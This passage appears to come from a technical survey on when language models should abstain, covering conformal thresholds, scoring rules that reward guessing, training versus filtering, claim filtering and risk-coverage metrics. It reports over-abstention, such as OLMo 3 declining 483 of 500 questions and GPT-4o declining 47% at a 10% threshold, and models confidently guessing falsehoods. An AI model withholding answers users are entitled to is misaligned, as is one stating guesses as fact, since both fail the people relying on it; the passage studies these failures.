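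Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that conformal risk control can fail badly for losses of this kind. Their general remedy replaces each case's loss with the highest value it takes at that setting or any more cautious one. This does not work for selective risk. A right answer would score 0 instead of −α, because the system would abstain on it at a strict enough threshold. Right answers could then no longer offset wrong ones, and no threshold would pass. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also describes a milder version that applies the same operation to the average loss instead of to each case, so that a threshold passes only if all stricter ones do.

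*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* instead adds a margin for instability, which depends on how much the chosen threshold would move if the held-out set gained or lost one case. The margin is small when the score ranks cases well. In a test on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the target was 90% accuracy and the estimated margin was 0.6 percentage points. Adding the margin raised accuracy from just below 90% to just above it. Learn then Test was more cautious, and its results varied more. The margin is estimated by resampling the held-out set, but nobody has proved that this estimate is reliable in general.

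Some margin is necessary. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed a counterexample to a simpler rule that uses the loosest threshold at which the number of errors plus one is at most α times the number of accepted cases. With 25 held-out cases and a 20% limit, the rule's average selective risk was 20.8%. The excess is small and the example is artificial, but it shows that adding one imaginary error is not always enough to keep the average risk within the limit.

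Wang and colleagues' own method starts from a threshold shown to be safe on a separate set of labelled cases, then loosens it by a limited amount. Suppose the system accepts 500 of 1,000 cases at the safe threshold and makes 20 errors, and the error limit is 20% of accepted cases. The system could accept another 100 cases even if every one were wrong, because 120 errors in 600 accepted cases is exactly 20%. The actual calculation also allows for uncertainty about the safe threshold. It assumes the cases are independent and come from the same distribution, and that the designer keeps the data for each step separate.

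This worst-case reasoning makes the method very cautious. With a 20% error limit on CommonsenseQA, the safe threshold let Qwen2.5-32B answer 67% of questions with a 5.4% error rate. Loosening the threshold raised coverage to 78% and the error rate to 7.8%. Choosing the starting threshold for coverage instead of for its safety margin let the model answer nearly every question with a 16% error rate, still well within the limit. Learn then Test had higher coverage than the looser of Wang and colleagues' two versions in 51 of 60 comparisons. It also gives a guarantee about the particular threshold in use, so it is the better default on this evidence.

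### A separate limit for each group

The designer can protect a group, such as people asking about rare drugs, by setting a separate threshold for each group and dividing δ among the groups. All the error limits then hold together with probability 1 − δ.

Salem and colleagues arrange the groups in a hierarchy, such as all questions, then subjects, then levels of difficulty within each subject. The system first tries the threshold for the most specific group. If that group has no valid threshold, or the case falls below it, the system tries the next broader group. The broader group's threshold applies only to cases left unanswered at narrower levels, which tend to be harder, so Salem and colleagues set it using only such cases. A strict guarantee also requires separate held-out data for each level. Their experiments reuse the same data across levels, which adds a small error that they estimate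 but do not rule out.

They tested this on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with a 10% limit and δ at 5%. The table compares the method with a single threshold over 500 random splits.

| Model | Coverage, single threshold | Coverage, group thresholds | Splits over the limit, single | Splits over the limit, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9.0% | 0% |
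| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

The single threshold exceeded the limit in about twice as many splits as δ allows. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small held-out set of about 586 questions, but the exact bound is valid for any sample size. A more likely reason is that they tried 100 thresholds without correcting for the search, and that chance variation in the test questions also added to the count. Their group method has the same flaw because it divides δ among the groups but not among the thresholds within each group.

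The experiment is also a weak test of protection for groups. ARC-Challenge has no subject labels, so Salem and colleagues grouped questions only by difficulty, with three levels defined by the model's own confidence. Groups based on something else, such as the type of drug, could behave differently.

Small groups may also have too few cases to pass. Salem and colleagues include any group with at least 30 held-out cases. With five groups and δ at 5%, each group must pass at 1%. For a 10% error limit, that takes at least 44 accepted cases with no errors. A group of 30 could never pass, so its members would get answers only under a broader group's threshold, which doesn't guarantee the error limit for them in particular. A designer who wants that guarantee for a rare group has to collect more cases from it.

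### When no threshold passes

Sometimes no threshold passes, and the system must then abstain on everything. Dong and Shinnou counted how often this happened in 100 random splits of CommonsenseQA with a 5% limit. They based the confidence score on the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers per question.

| Model | Error rate, answering everything | Splits with no threshold, exact bound | Splits with no threshold, Hoeffding | Coverage when a threshold passed, exact bound |
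|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17% | 0 | 19 | 66% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 18% | 0 | 7 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 0 | 89 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24% | 34 | 100 | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 0 | 100 | 39% |
| Vicuna-13B | 35% | 86 | 100 | 4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 41% | 100 | 100 | – |

Less accurate models more often have no passing threshold, but accuracy is not the only factor. Llama-3.1-8B made more errors than Qwen2.5-3B, yet with the exact bound it had a passing threshold in every split, presumably because its score better separated right answers from wrong ones at the top of the ranking. The choice of bound also matters, since Llama-3.1-8B had no passing threshold in any split with Hoeffding's inequality.

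When few thresholds pass, those that do may have passed by chance. Vicuna-13B had a passing threshold in only 14 splits, and its average error rate on new questions in those splits was 5.5%, above the limit. Even with a proper correction, δ limits how often the procedure returns a bad threshold across all held-out sets, but not the share of bad thresholds among those that pass. A designer who barely finds a passing threshold after many failed attempts with other models or scores should therefore confirm it on new data.

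When no threshold passes, the designer's next step depends on why. If the most confident cases include few errors but are too few to meet the bound, labelling more cases may be enough. If errors are common even among the most confident cases, more data will only confirm the problem, and the system needs a better score or model. Zhou and Wang found this second problem with detectors of faulty machine sounds, which separated missed faults from other cases only slightly better than chance. With error limits of 20% or less, every method with a valid guarantee abstained on almost everything.

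The designer can also accept a higher limit. With the Bonferroni correction, the bounds for all the thresholds hold simultaneously, so the designer can choose the limit after seeing them. In the 500-case example, the corrected bound for the second threshold is 5.5%, so a designer who could accept 6% instead of 5% could answer 40% of cases instead of 20%. With fixed-sequence testing, a second run at a higher limit on the same data gives another chance to pass by luck, so the designer should divide δ between the two runs in advance or use a new held-out set for the second.

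A threshold that passes on held-out cases is not guaranteed to work on new cases that differ from them. In Brom and Li's study, a threshold set on English text for 95% accuracy reached that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other language settings.

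## Applying thresholds to language model answers and reasoning steps

A language model can abstain by replying "I don't know", but most tests developers use to compare models give no credit for that reply, and models often guess instead. A designer can try to change this through scoring or training, or can leave the model as it is and filter its output.

### Why marking only right answers rewards guessing

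Many tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any answer with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, so the break-even probability is zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a major reason why models still state plausible falsehoods. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

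Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, one model abstains and the other guesses, getting 4 right. With one point per right answer and no penalty for wrong ones, the model that abstains scores 60 and the model that guesses scores 64. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, the first still scores 60, but the second scores 64 − (3 × 36) = −44.

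Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong. They therefore doubt that adding a few special tests for false statements will help, because developers will still choose models mainly by their scores on the popular tests. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

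They also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models from late 2025, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This reduced errors in all four models but also removed some correct answers, so the models would score lower in a ranking by accuracy.

Some gaps in a model's knowledge are unavoidable. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can avoid false answers by abstaining. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and replied "I don't know" to every other question would never state a falsehood, though it would seldom be useful.

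### Stating a confidence target in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold t in each test question, along with a penalty for wrong answers that makes t the break-even probability for answering. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), which is 3 points at a threshold of 0.75. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, a misprint that would lower the break-even probability to two thirds.) The 2026 version instead gives 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which leads to the same decisions.

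Test designers have long penalised errors, but usually without stating the penalty in the instructions. A model that often abstains then does best under some thresholds, and one that rarely abstains does best under others. If the instructions state the threshold, a single model can do well under all of them by answering whenever its chance of being right meets the threshold. Kalai and colleagues want to add these instructions to tests developers already use, such as SWE-bench, which measures how well models fix software. They accept that the thresholds will be somewhat arbitrary, because the real harm of an error depends on who uses the answer and for what.

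### How models respond to a stated threshold

The proposal works only if models adjust to the threshold stated in the question. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports that the four leading models in the 2026 study abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.90, however, all four scored lower than a model that always abstains, which means that fewer than 75% and 90% of their answers, respectively, were right.

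Smaller models hardly adjusted. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 short factual questions. Some prompts gave only the scoring rule, while others also told the model to reply with just its answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on average.

| Prompt | No threshold | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
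| Scoring rule and reply instruction | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

One line about the format of the reply raised abstention by about 70 percentage points, while raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 slightly lowered it. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is following the threshold. A better check is whether the model declines a question at one threshold but answers it at a stricter one, which is inconsistent unless its estimate of its chance of being correct has changed. With the scoring rule alone, this happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the worst version.

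Misjudging their own chances was only part of the models' difficulty. Moon also told them the probability that their answer was right and asked whether they would give it or abstain. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the 12 versions averaged 0.037. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.46. But when it had to judge its own answers under the reply instruction, its abstention rate rose by only 3.4 percentage points as the threshold increased from 0.50 to 0.90.

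The reply instruction also caused over-abstention, in which a system withholds answers worth giving. At a threshold of 0.50, OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions. When told never to abstain, it had answered 32% of those correctly. Its mistake was to treat all the questions alike, regardless of how likely it was to answer each one correctly. The 32% figure alone does not show this mistake, since an answer with a 32% chance of being right should be declined at this threshold.

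Moon showed this by asking each model whether its own answer was correct, recalibrating the resulting score and applying the threshold outside the model. At a threshold of 0.50, the models answered 46% of questions on average with this filter and got 71% of those right. With the reply instruction, they answered 7% and got 82% of those right. Since a wrong answer at this threshold loses 1 point, the models earned about 18 points per 100 questions with the filter and about 5 with the instruction.

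The filter did well partly because Moon calibrated it on labels from the same questions, leaving out each question's own label when scoring it. When calibrated on TriviaQA questions and used on PopQA questions, the filter scored worse at 0.75 than always abstaining. Larger models can also abstain too much. Moon notes that in an earlier experiment, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%.

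### Training a model to abstain or filtering its answers

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared training with filtering on the model Qwen3-14B. For a threshold τ, their score gives 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering and abstaining have the same expected score when the probability of being right is τ. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

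The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning. The model generates several responses to a question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They tried four versions of this training, with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and ran each version three times. The two filters left the model's answers unchanged. One used the model's calibrated probability that its answer was true. The other was a learned selector, a copy of the model trained on 8,000 labelled answers to predict which were right.

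The tests used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which was used in reinforcement learning. The table averages the results at the two thresholds and shows only the best of the four trained versions.

| Method | TriviaQA score | Coverage | Selective risk | NQ-Open score | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the threshold, no training | −0.141 | 79% | 43% | −0.279 | 57% | 74% |
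| Reinforcement learning | 0.009 | 28% | 22% | −0.023 | 10% | 49% |
| Filter on the model's own score | 0.024 | 20% | 23% | −0.031 | 11% | 64% |
| Learned selector | 0.043 | 31% | 15% | −0.012 | 10% | 43% |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

On TriviaQA, the learned selector answered more questions than the reinforcement-learning version and made fewer errors per answer. At a threshold of 0.85, the other filter abstained far too often, answering only two of 2,000 questions. The selector answered 21% of them, with an error rate of 11%.

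On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, every method did worse than always abstaining. At a threshold of 0.65, answering scores better than abstaining only if fewer than 35% of the answers are wrong, but 46% of the selector's answers were wrong. Terven and colleagues had trained and calibrated the selector only on TriviaQA. Grading explains some of the loss, because the automatic grader accepted only answers that matched a listed one. It had marked 40 right answers wrong among 150 reviewed responses from the two sets. Correcting the reviewed cases raised the selector's NQ-Open score to −0.004, too close to zero to distinguish from always abstaining.

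The reinforcement learning results varied from run to run. One possible reason is that the training compares each response's score with the average of the others in its group. If all eight responses to a question attempt an answer, a right one scores 1 more than a wrong one whatever the threshold, so the threshold affects the comparison only when some responses abstain. Terven and colleagues tested only one model on a small training budget, and they do not conclude that reinforcement learning can't teach abstention.

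Their comparison does not distinguish between two ways training can reduce errors. A trained model may become better at declining questions it would get wrong, or it may answer more questions correctly. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects by comparing methods at the same coverage.

A model trained to abstain can have a lower error rate than a filtered model without being any better at choosing when to abstain. Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a filter withholds 30 of its answers, of which 24 are wrong. This leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, or 23%. A version of the model trained to abstain might also decline 30 questions, including 24 that the original would have got wrong, but answer 4 more of the remaining 70 correctly. It would make 12 errors, or 17%.

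The result was similar for TruthRL, a method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives abstentions a value in between. Zhang and colleagues tested it on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. Of the questions that TruthRL declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong. The figure for a filter based on semantic entropy was almost the same, at 84.6%, and TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

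Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models only for accuracy and then filtered their answers with a classifier that uses the models' internal activations. The table compares this method with three kinds of abstention training. Each row gives average error rates at the coverage of that row's abstention-trained model, so the rows are not comparable.

| Abstention training method | Abstention training | Filtering the original model | Accuracy training, then filtering |
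|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The advantage over TruthRL is small and comes from one of the three models, Qwen3-8B. On the other two, TruthRL had a slightly lower error rate on average. A stronger argument for filtering is that a designer can change the threshold at any time. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, and in eight of nine settings its coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points. But *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting this reward gave direct control over the balance between accuracy and false answers, including on maths problems. The reward's effect may therefore depend on the task or the training method.

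Abstention learned in training can also be fragile. Moon trained OLMo 3 on questions with stated thresholds of 0.50 and 0.90. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answered about 1% of questions, but it answered more than 90% when the prompt also asked it to keep replies to a few words. Given these results, a designer should usually train the model to answer well and apply the threshold in a separate filter. The filter needs refitting after each round of training, because Zhang and colleagues found that training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals.

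### Removing doubtful claims from a long answer

A long answer can contain a few false claims among many true ones, and withholding all of it would waste the true ones. In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed conformal factuality, which applies conformal prediction to separate claims. The designer:

1. splits each held-out answer into claims, scores each claim and labels it true or false;
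2. notes the highest score of any false claim in each answer, or zero if there is none;
3. sorts these values and, with 99 held-out answers and a 10% limit, takes the 90th lowest as the threshold;
4. keeps only the claims in a new answer that score above the threshold.

Suppose a biography makes four claims, with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40, and only the claim scored 0.60 is false. Any threshold that removes it also removes the true claim scored 0.40. If the threshold calculated from the held-out answers is 0.70, the filtered biography has two claims, both true.

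The method guarantees that, on average over held-out sets, at least 90% of filtered answers will contain no false claim. This is stricter than requiring 90% of claims to be true. If answers have ten claims each and errors are independent, each claim must be true about 99% of the time. The method can therefore remove many claims, and an answer with none left counts as a success because it contains no false claim. A designer should check how many true claims remain as well as how many answers are free of errors.

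Removing claims one at a time can also change the meaning of what remains. If an answer includes the claim that a treatment is safe, with a score of 0.90, and the claim that it is unsafe in pregnancy, with a score of 0.60, a threshold of 0.70 removes only the warning about pregnancy.

### Removing the steps that depend on a weak one

A step in an argument may rely on earlier ones, so deleting a doubtful step can leave later steps without support. Maxon Rubin-Toles and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with coherent factuality, which requires every remaining step to be correct and to follow from the question and the other remaining steps. Their method records which steps depend on which, and keeps a step only if it also keeps everything the step relies on.

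Suppose someone asks a language model how much syrup to give a child who weighs 44 pounds, and the label says that 5 ml contains 50 mg of the drug. The model's reasoning has five steps, and each step's score is the estimated probability that it is correct if all the earlier steps are correct.

| Step | Relies on | Score | Filtering each step at 0.80 | Requiring support as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
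| 1. The child weighs about 20 kg | The question | 0.97 | Kept | Kept |
| 2. The syrup contains 10 mg per ml | The question | 0.96 | Kept | Kept |
| 3. The dose is 15 mg per kg | The model's memory | 0.55 | Removed | Removed |
| 4. The child needs 300 mg | Steps 1 and 3 | 0.94 | Kept | Removed |
| 5. The child needs 30 ml of syrup | Steps 2 and 4 | 0.95 | Kept | Removed |

Filtering each step separately removes the doubtful dose but keeps the instruction to give 30 ml. The final step scores 0.95 because its arithmetic is almost certainly right, but the probability that all five steps are right is 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.55 × 0.94 × 0.95, or about 0.46. Keeping a step only if the steps it depends on are also kept leaves the child's weight and the strength of the syrup, which are both right with probability 0.93. These facts don't answer the question, so the system has to abstain on the amount.

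The system can continue by looking up the dose. If this raises the score of step 3 to 0.99, the whole argument reaches 0.82, which is above the threshold of 0.80. Otherwise, the system can give the conditional conclusion that if the dose is 15 mg per kg, the child needs 30 ml. This conclusion has a probability of about 0.83 because it no longer depends on whether step 3 is true.

The designer sets the threshold on held-out arguments, as with separate claims, but counts a filtered argument as a failure if any remaining step is wrong or unsupported. This protects against mistakes in the record of dependencies, because the threshold rises if the program often misses a link and keeps unsupported steps. The program can also make the opposite mistake of removing supported steps, which causes over-abstention. For example, if step 4 also followed from a dosing chart in the question, but the program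 had recorded only its link to step 3, removing step 3 would also remove step 4, which is well supported, and everything after it.

### Checking conditions in scientific claims

The claim-checking system of Abdaljalil and colleagues, from February 2026, also works on parts of an answer, checking each condition of a claim separately. It requires support for every critical condition only on SciFact. On PubMedQA, one supported critical condition is enough for a "yes" if no other is contradicted. This rule would be dangerous for the syrup question because it lets the system answer even when evidence for the other conditions is missing.

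Abdaljalil and colleagues removed each part of the system to test whether it helped. When they checked each PubMedQA question as a single condition instead of splitting it, the error rate at 80% coverage was 47.2%, compared with 65.6% when GPT-5.2 did the splitting and 66.3% when Mistral Large did. On SciFact, the change made almost no difference. They attribute the lower error rates to earlier abstention, but this can't explain a gap between systems that answer the same share of cases. Accuracy at full coverage also rose, from 35% and 37.5% with splitting to 55% without it, so the splitting or the rule for combining the conditions was probably introducing errors.

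Another variant skipped the check against the evidence, so it answered "not enough information" every time. It scored 100% on SciFact, while a variant that had to choose between "supported" and "refuted" scored 0%. These scores are possible only if every SciFact case in the test was labelled "not enough information". The full system chose that label in about 40% of cases and wrongly found support or contradiction in the rest. Such a test can detect unjustified verdicts but not over-abstention, because no case had enough evidence for a verdict.

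### Checking premises before solving a problem

A system can also remove doubtful premises before it starts reasoning, so that it does not later have to delete steps built on them. *Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) tests this on mathematical word problems. The model first lists the premises it needs, then labels each one as supported by the question or missing, and finally solves the problem using only the supported ones. If an essential premise is missing, the model is instructed to give a conditional answer or explain why no exact answer is possible.

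They tested the method on three small models and three sets of school-level problems. With it, Mistral-7B solved 48% of GSM8K, 64% of MultiArith and 74% of SVAMP, 4 to 8 percentage points more than with ordinary step-by-step prompting. The gains were marginal for Phi-3.5 Mini, which was already strong. Some of the improvement may come from listing the premises rather than rejecting any, since school problems usually include all the information needed.

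Abdaljalil and colleagues prove that no unsupported premise can affect the answer if the audit is perfect. In practice, the model that might invent a premise also has to judge it, and they warn that its audit may be too lenient, which lets invented premises through, or too strict, which causes over-abstention. Over-abstention grows with the length of the argument. If the audit wrongly rejects 4% of sound premises and a problem needs five of them, up to 20% of solvable problems will lose a premise they need. The published results give only accuracy, so they do not show how often this happened.

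## Measuring whether abstention is worth its cost

A system that abstains can look accurate simply because it answers few questions. To judge whether abstaining is worthwhile, an evaluator has to weigh the errors the system avoids against the correct answers it withholds.

### Drawing and reading a risk–coverage curve

To draw the curve, the evaluator sorts the cases from most to least confident and calculates the selective risk after each one. In the 100-case example, 40 cases have a score of 0.95, 30 have 0.80 and 30 have 0.60, with 2, 6 and 12 expected errors respectively. Because many cases share a score, the curve could depend on the order in which tied cases are stored. *ShiftGuard* (2026) avoids this by using the risk expected if tied cases were randomly ordered, so the expected errors rise evenly within each tied group.

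| Coverage | Expected errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 5% |
| 50% | 4 | 8% |
| 60% | 6 | 10% |
| 70% | 8 | 11.4% |
| 80% | 12 | 15% |
| 90% | 16 | 17.8% |
| 100% | 20 | 20% |

The curve is flat at 5% up to 40% coverage and then rises. It bends between the points at 40%, 70% and 100%, so joining them with straight lines would give wrong values, such as 14.3% instead of 15% at 80% coverage.

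If an office's staff can handle 20 of every 100 cases, the system must answer the other 80, so the office needs to know the risk at a fixed coverage, which is 15% at 80% coverage. A designer with an error limit needs to know the coverage at a fixed risk. For a limit of 10%, the coverage is 60%, or 40% if the system can't choose at random which tied cases to answer.

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarises selective risk across all coverages in one number. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calculates it by averaging the selective risks for the first case, the first two cases, and so on up to all cases. A lower AURC is better. Here it is 0.096, so the average selective risk at a randomly chosen coverage is 9.6%.

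### Flaws in the area under the curve

Nobody picks a coverage at random, and the area gives most weight to errors that matter mainly at very low coverage. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, show that an error in the answer ranked j-th out of n adds

(1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n)/n

to the area. With 100 cases, an error in the most confident answer adds 0.052, one in the 50th adds 0.007 and one in the last adds 0.0001.

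This weighting can favour the worse system. Suppose two systems each answer ten questions. System A gets its most confident and least confident answers wrong, while System B gets its fourth, fifth and sixth most confident answers wrong.

| Coverage | Selective risk, System A | Selective risk, System B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 30% | 33% | 0% |
| 40% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
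| 100% | 20% | 30% |
| Area under the curve | 0.303 | 0.259 |

System B has the better area, but System A makes fewer errors at every coverage level of 50% or higher. System A also ranks its answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.50 against 0.43. System B is better only for someone who wants answers to three or fewer of the ten questions.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) found the same problem when comparing two methods on CIFAR-10 images. One method was more accurate and ranked its predictions better by confidence, but had a worse area under the risk-coverage curve because a handful of its hundreds of errors were very confident. The images it got wrong with such confidence were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so a few bad labels can determine which method scores better.

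The area also depends on both a system's accuracy and the quality of its confidence scores. If the scores are random, selective risk is the same at every coverage, and the area equals the error rate. A system that is right 91% of the time and has random scores therefore gets an area of 0.09. That is better than the 100-case system's 0.096, although only the 100-case system benefits from a threshold. For this reason, *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) compares areas only between scores applied to the same answers.

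An area also means little unless the evaluator says which range of coverage it includes. If 63% of answers are right and the scores rank them perfectly, the area is about 0.08 over the whole curve but about 0.01 up to 73.7% coverage. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* describes an attempt to reproduce an earlier study whose range could not be determined.

### Proposed corrections

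One correction is to subtract the area that a perfect ranking of the same answers would have. In the 100-case example, a perfect ranking puts all 80 right answers first and has an area of 0.022, which leaves an excess of about 0.07. But the excess depends on accuracy. With random scores, the excess is about 0.18 for a system that is wrong 20% of the time and 0.05 for one that is wrong 5% of the time, even though the rankings are equally useless.

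*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) instead divides the excess by the excess of a random ranking, so a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1, whatever the accuracy. The 100-case system scores about 0.41. Dividing this way makes scores easier to compare across systems, but the most confident errors still carry the same disproportionate weight.

Traub and colleagues change what the curve measures. At each coverage, they divide the number of wrong answers by all cases instead of by the answered ones. The area under this new curve, which they call AUGRC, is the share of all cases that get a wrong answer, averaged over every coverage. For a system with accuracy p, it equals

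p(1 − p)(1 − AUROC) + (1 − p)²/2.

In the 100-case example, this is 0.041 + 0.020 = 0.061. A perfect ranking would remove the 0.041, but only more correct answers would reduce the 0.020. In the ten-question example, System A scores 0.10 and System B 0.165, so the better system now ranks first. The choice of measure often matters in practice. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six sets of images, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six sets.

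AUGRC adds nothing to AUROC, however, when an evaluator compares two confidence scores for the same answers. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that the two metrics must then put the scores in the same order, because accuracy is equal. AUGRC still averages over coverages that nobody would use. Traub and colleagues suggest limiting the area to the relevant range, which is sensible if the evaluator fixes that range before seeing the results. If the system will run at one known threshold, the evaluator doesn't need an average.

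### Utility at a fixed threshold

A system's utility at a threshold τ is its average score per question under the scoring rule of Terven and colleagues, which gives 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining:

U = coverage × (1 − selective risk − τ).

Since 1 − selective risk is the accuracy of the answers given, utility is positive only if that accuracy exceeds τ.

Suppose a bold system answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 16 wrong, while a cautious one answers 50 and gets 4 wrong. Their selective risks are 20% and 8%. At τ = 0.50, the bold system's utility is 0.80 × (1 − 0.20 − 0.50) = 0.24, and the cautious system's is 0.50 × (1 − 0.08 − 0.50) = 0.21.

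| τ | Utility of the bold system | Utility of the cautious system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.085 |
| 0.90 | −0.08 | 0.01 |

The two systems change order at 0.60 because the bold system gives 30 more answers than the cautious one and gets 18 more right, which is 60%. Those extra answers are worth having only if the user would accept answers that are right 60% of the time. At 0.90, using the bold system is worse than using no system.

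In Terven and colleagues' results on NQ-Open, the better of two abstention methods changed with the threshold. At 0.65, their learned selector had a utility of −0.016, compared with −0.060 for a filter based on the model's own score. At 0.85, the selector scored −0.008 and the filter scored −0.002, because the filter answered only one of the 500 questions and got it wrong.

Using a single τ treats all errors as equally bad. Lei and colleagues avoid this in UtilityBench, a set of 15,000 questions, by giving each question its own cost. A model should refuse half of the questions because they lack information or rest on a false premise. The researchers derived the costs from language models' judgments of which failures would have the worst consequences. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the resulting ranking agreed fairly well with one based on human judgments (rank correlation 0.71).

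Among the 20 models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62%. But Gemini refused 92% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and had the higher overall utility (0.82 against 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1). Extra reasoning did not reliably raise utility. With its reasoning mode on, MiMo V2.5 answered 74% of the answerable questions correctly instead of 60%, but its utility fell from 0.75 to 0.69 because it refused far fewer of the questions it should have refused.

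These rankings depend on the mix of questions. Models should refuse half of the questions in UtilityBench, which favours cautious models, and few real services receive so many unanswerable questions. The rankings also depend on the penalty for refusing an answerable question. They were fairly stable when Lei and colleagues varied this penalty from 0.5 to 4 times the reward for a right answer, but changed substantially at 16 times or more.

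### Common mistakes

The error rates of two systems are hard to compare if their coverage differs. Suppose a cautious system answers 50 questions in a test set with an 8% error rate, and a bold system answers more of them with a 20% error rate. If the bold system's 50 most confident answers include only 3 errors, its selective risk at the cautious system's coverage is 6%, and a stricter threshold would make it the better choice.

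Accuracy reported without coverage is even less informative, because models differ greatly in how often they answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average. The models' abstention rates therefore depended much more on their general willingness to answer than on whether a right answer was available.

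A system that never answers gets full marks on a test made up entirely of questions that call for abstention. *PhantomBench* (2026) guards against this by asking models about both invented and real concepts. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so part of their apparent success came from a general tendency to abstain. An evaluator should list "always abstain" as a baseline, with a utility of zero and no selective risk.

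Choosing the threshold on the test set makes results look better than they will be in use, because some thresholds do well on that set by luck. The evaluator should choose the threshold on other data, then report its coverage and risk on the test set. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures how well this works by the average gap between the target risk and the achieved risk. That measure treats a risk 2 points above the target the same as one 2 points below it, so an evaluator should also report how often the risk exceeded the target.

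An evaluator who tests several thresholds must calculate utility at each one before averaging. On TriviaQA, Terven and colleagues' filter answered 40.2% of questions at a threshold of 0.65 and 0.1% at 0.85. Its average utility across the two thresholds was 0.024. Putting the average coverage (20.2%), pooled selective risk (23.0%) and average threshold (0.75) into the formula instead gives 0.202 × 0.02, or 0.004. This is far too low because nearly all the answers came at 0.65, where errors are penalized less.

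Even a correctly calculated average across thresholds can mislead, because the lower threshold usually largely determines it. A system can score at most 0.35 at a threshold of 0.65 and 0.15 at 0.85. This is why the selector beat the filter on average on NQ-Open despite losing at 0.85.

### Unequal effects on groups

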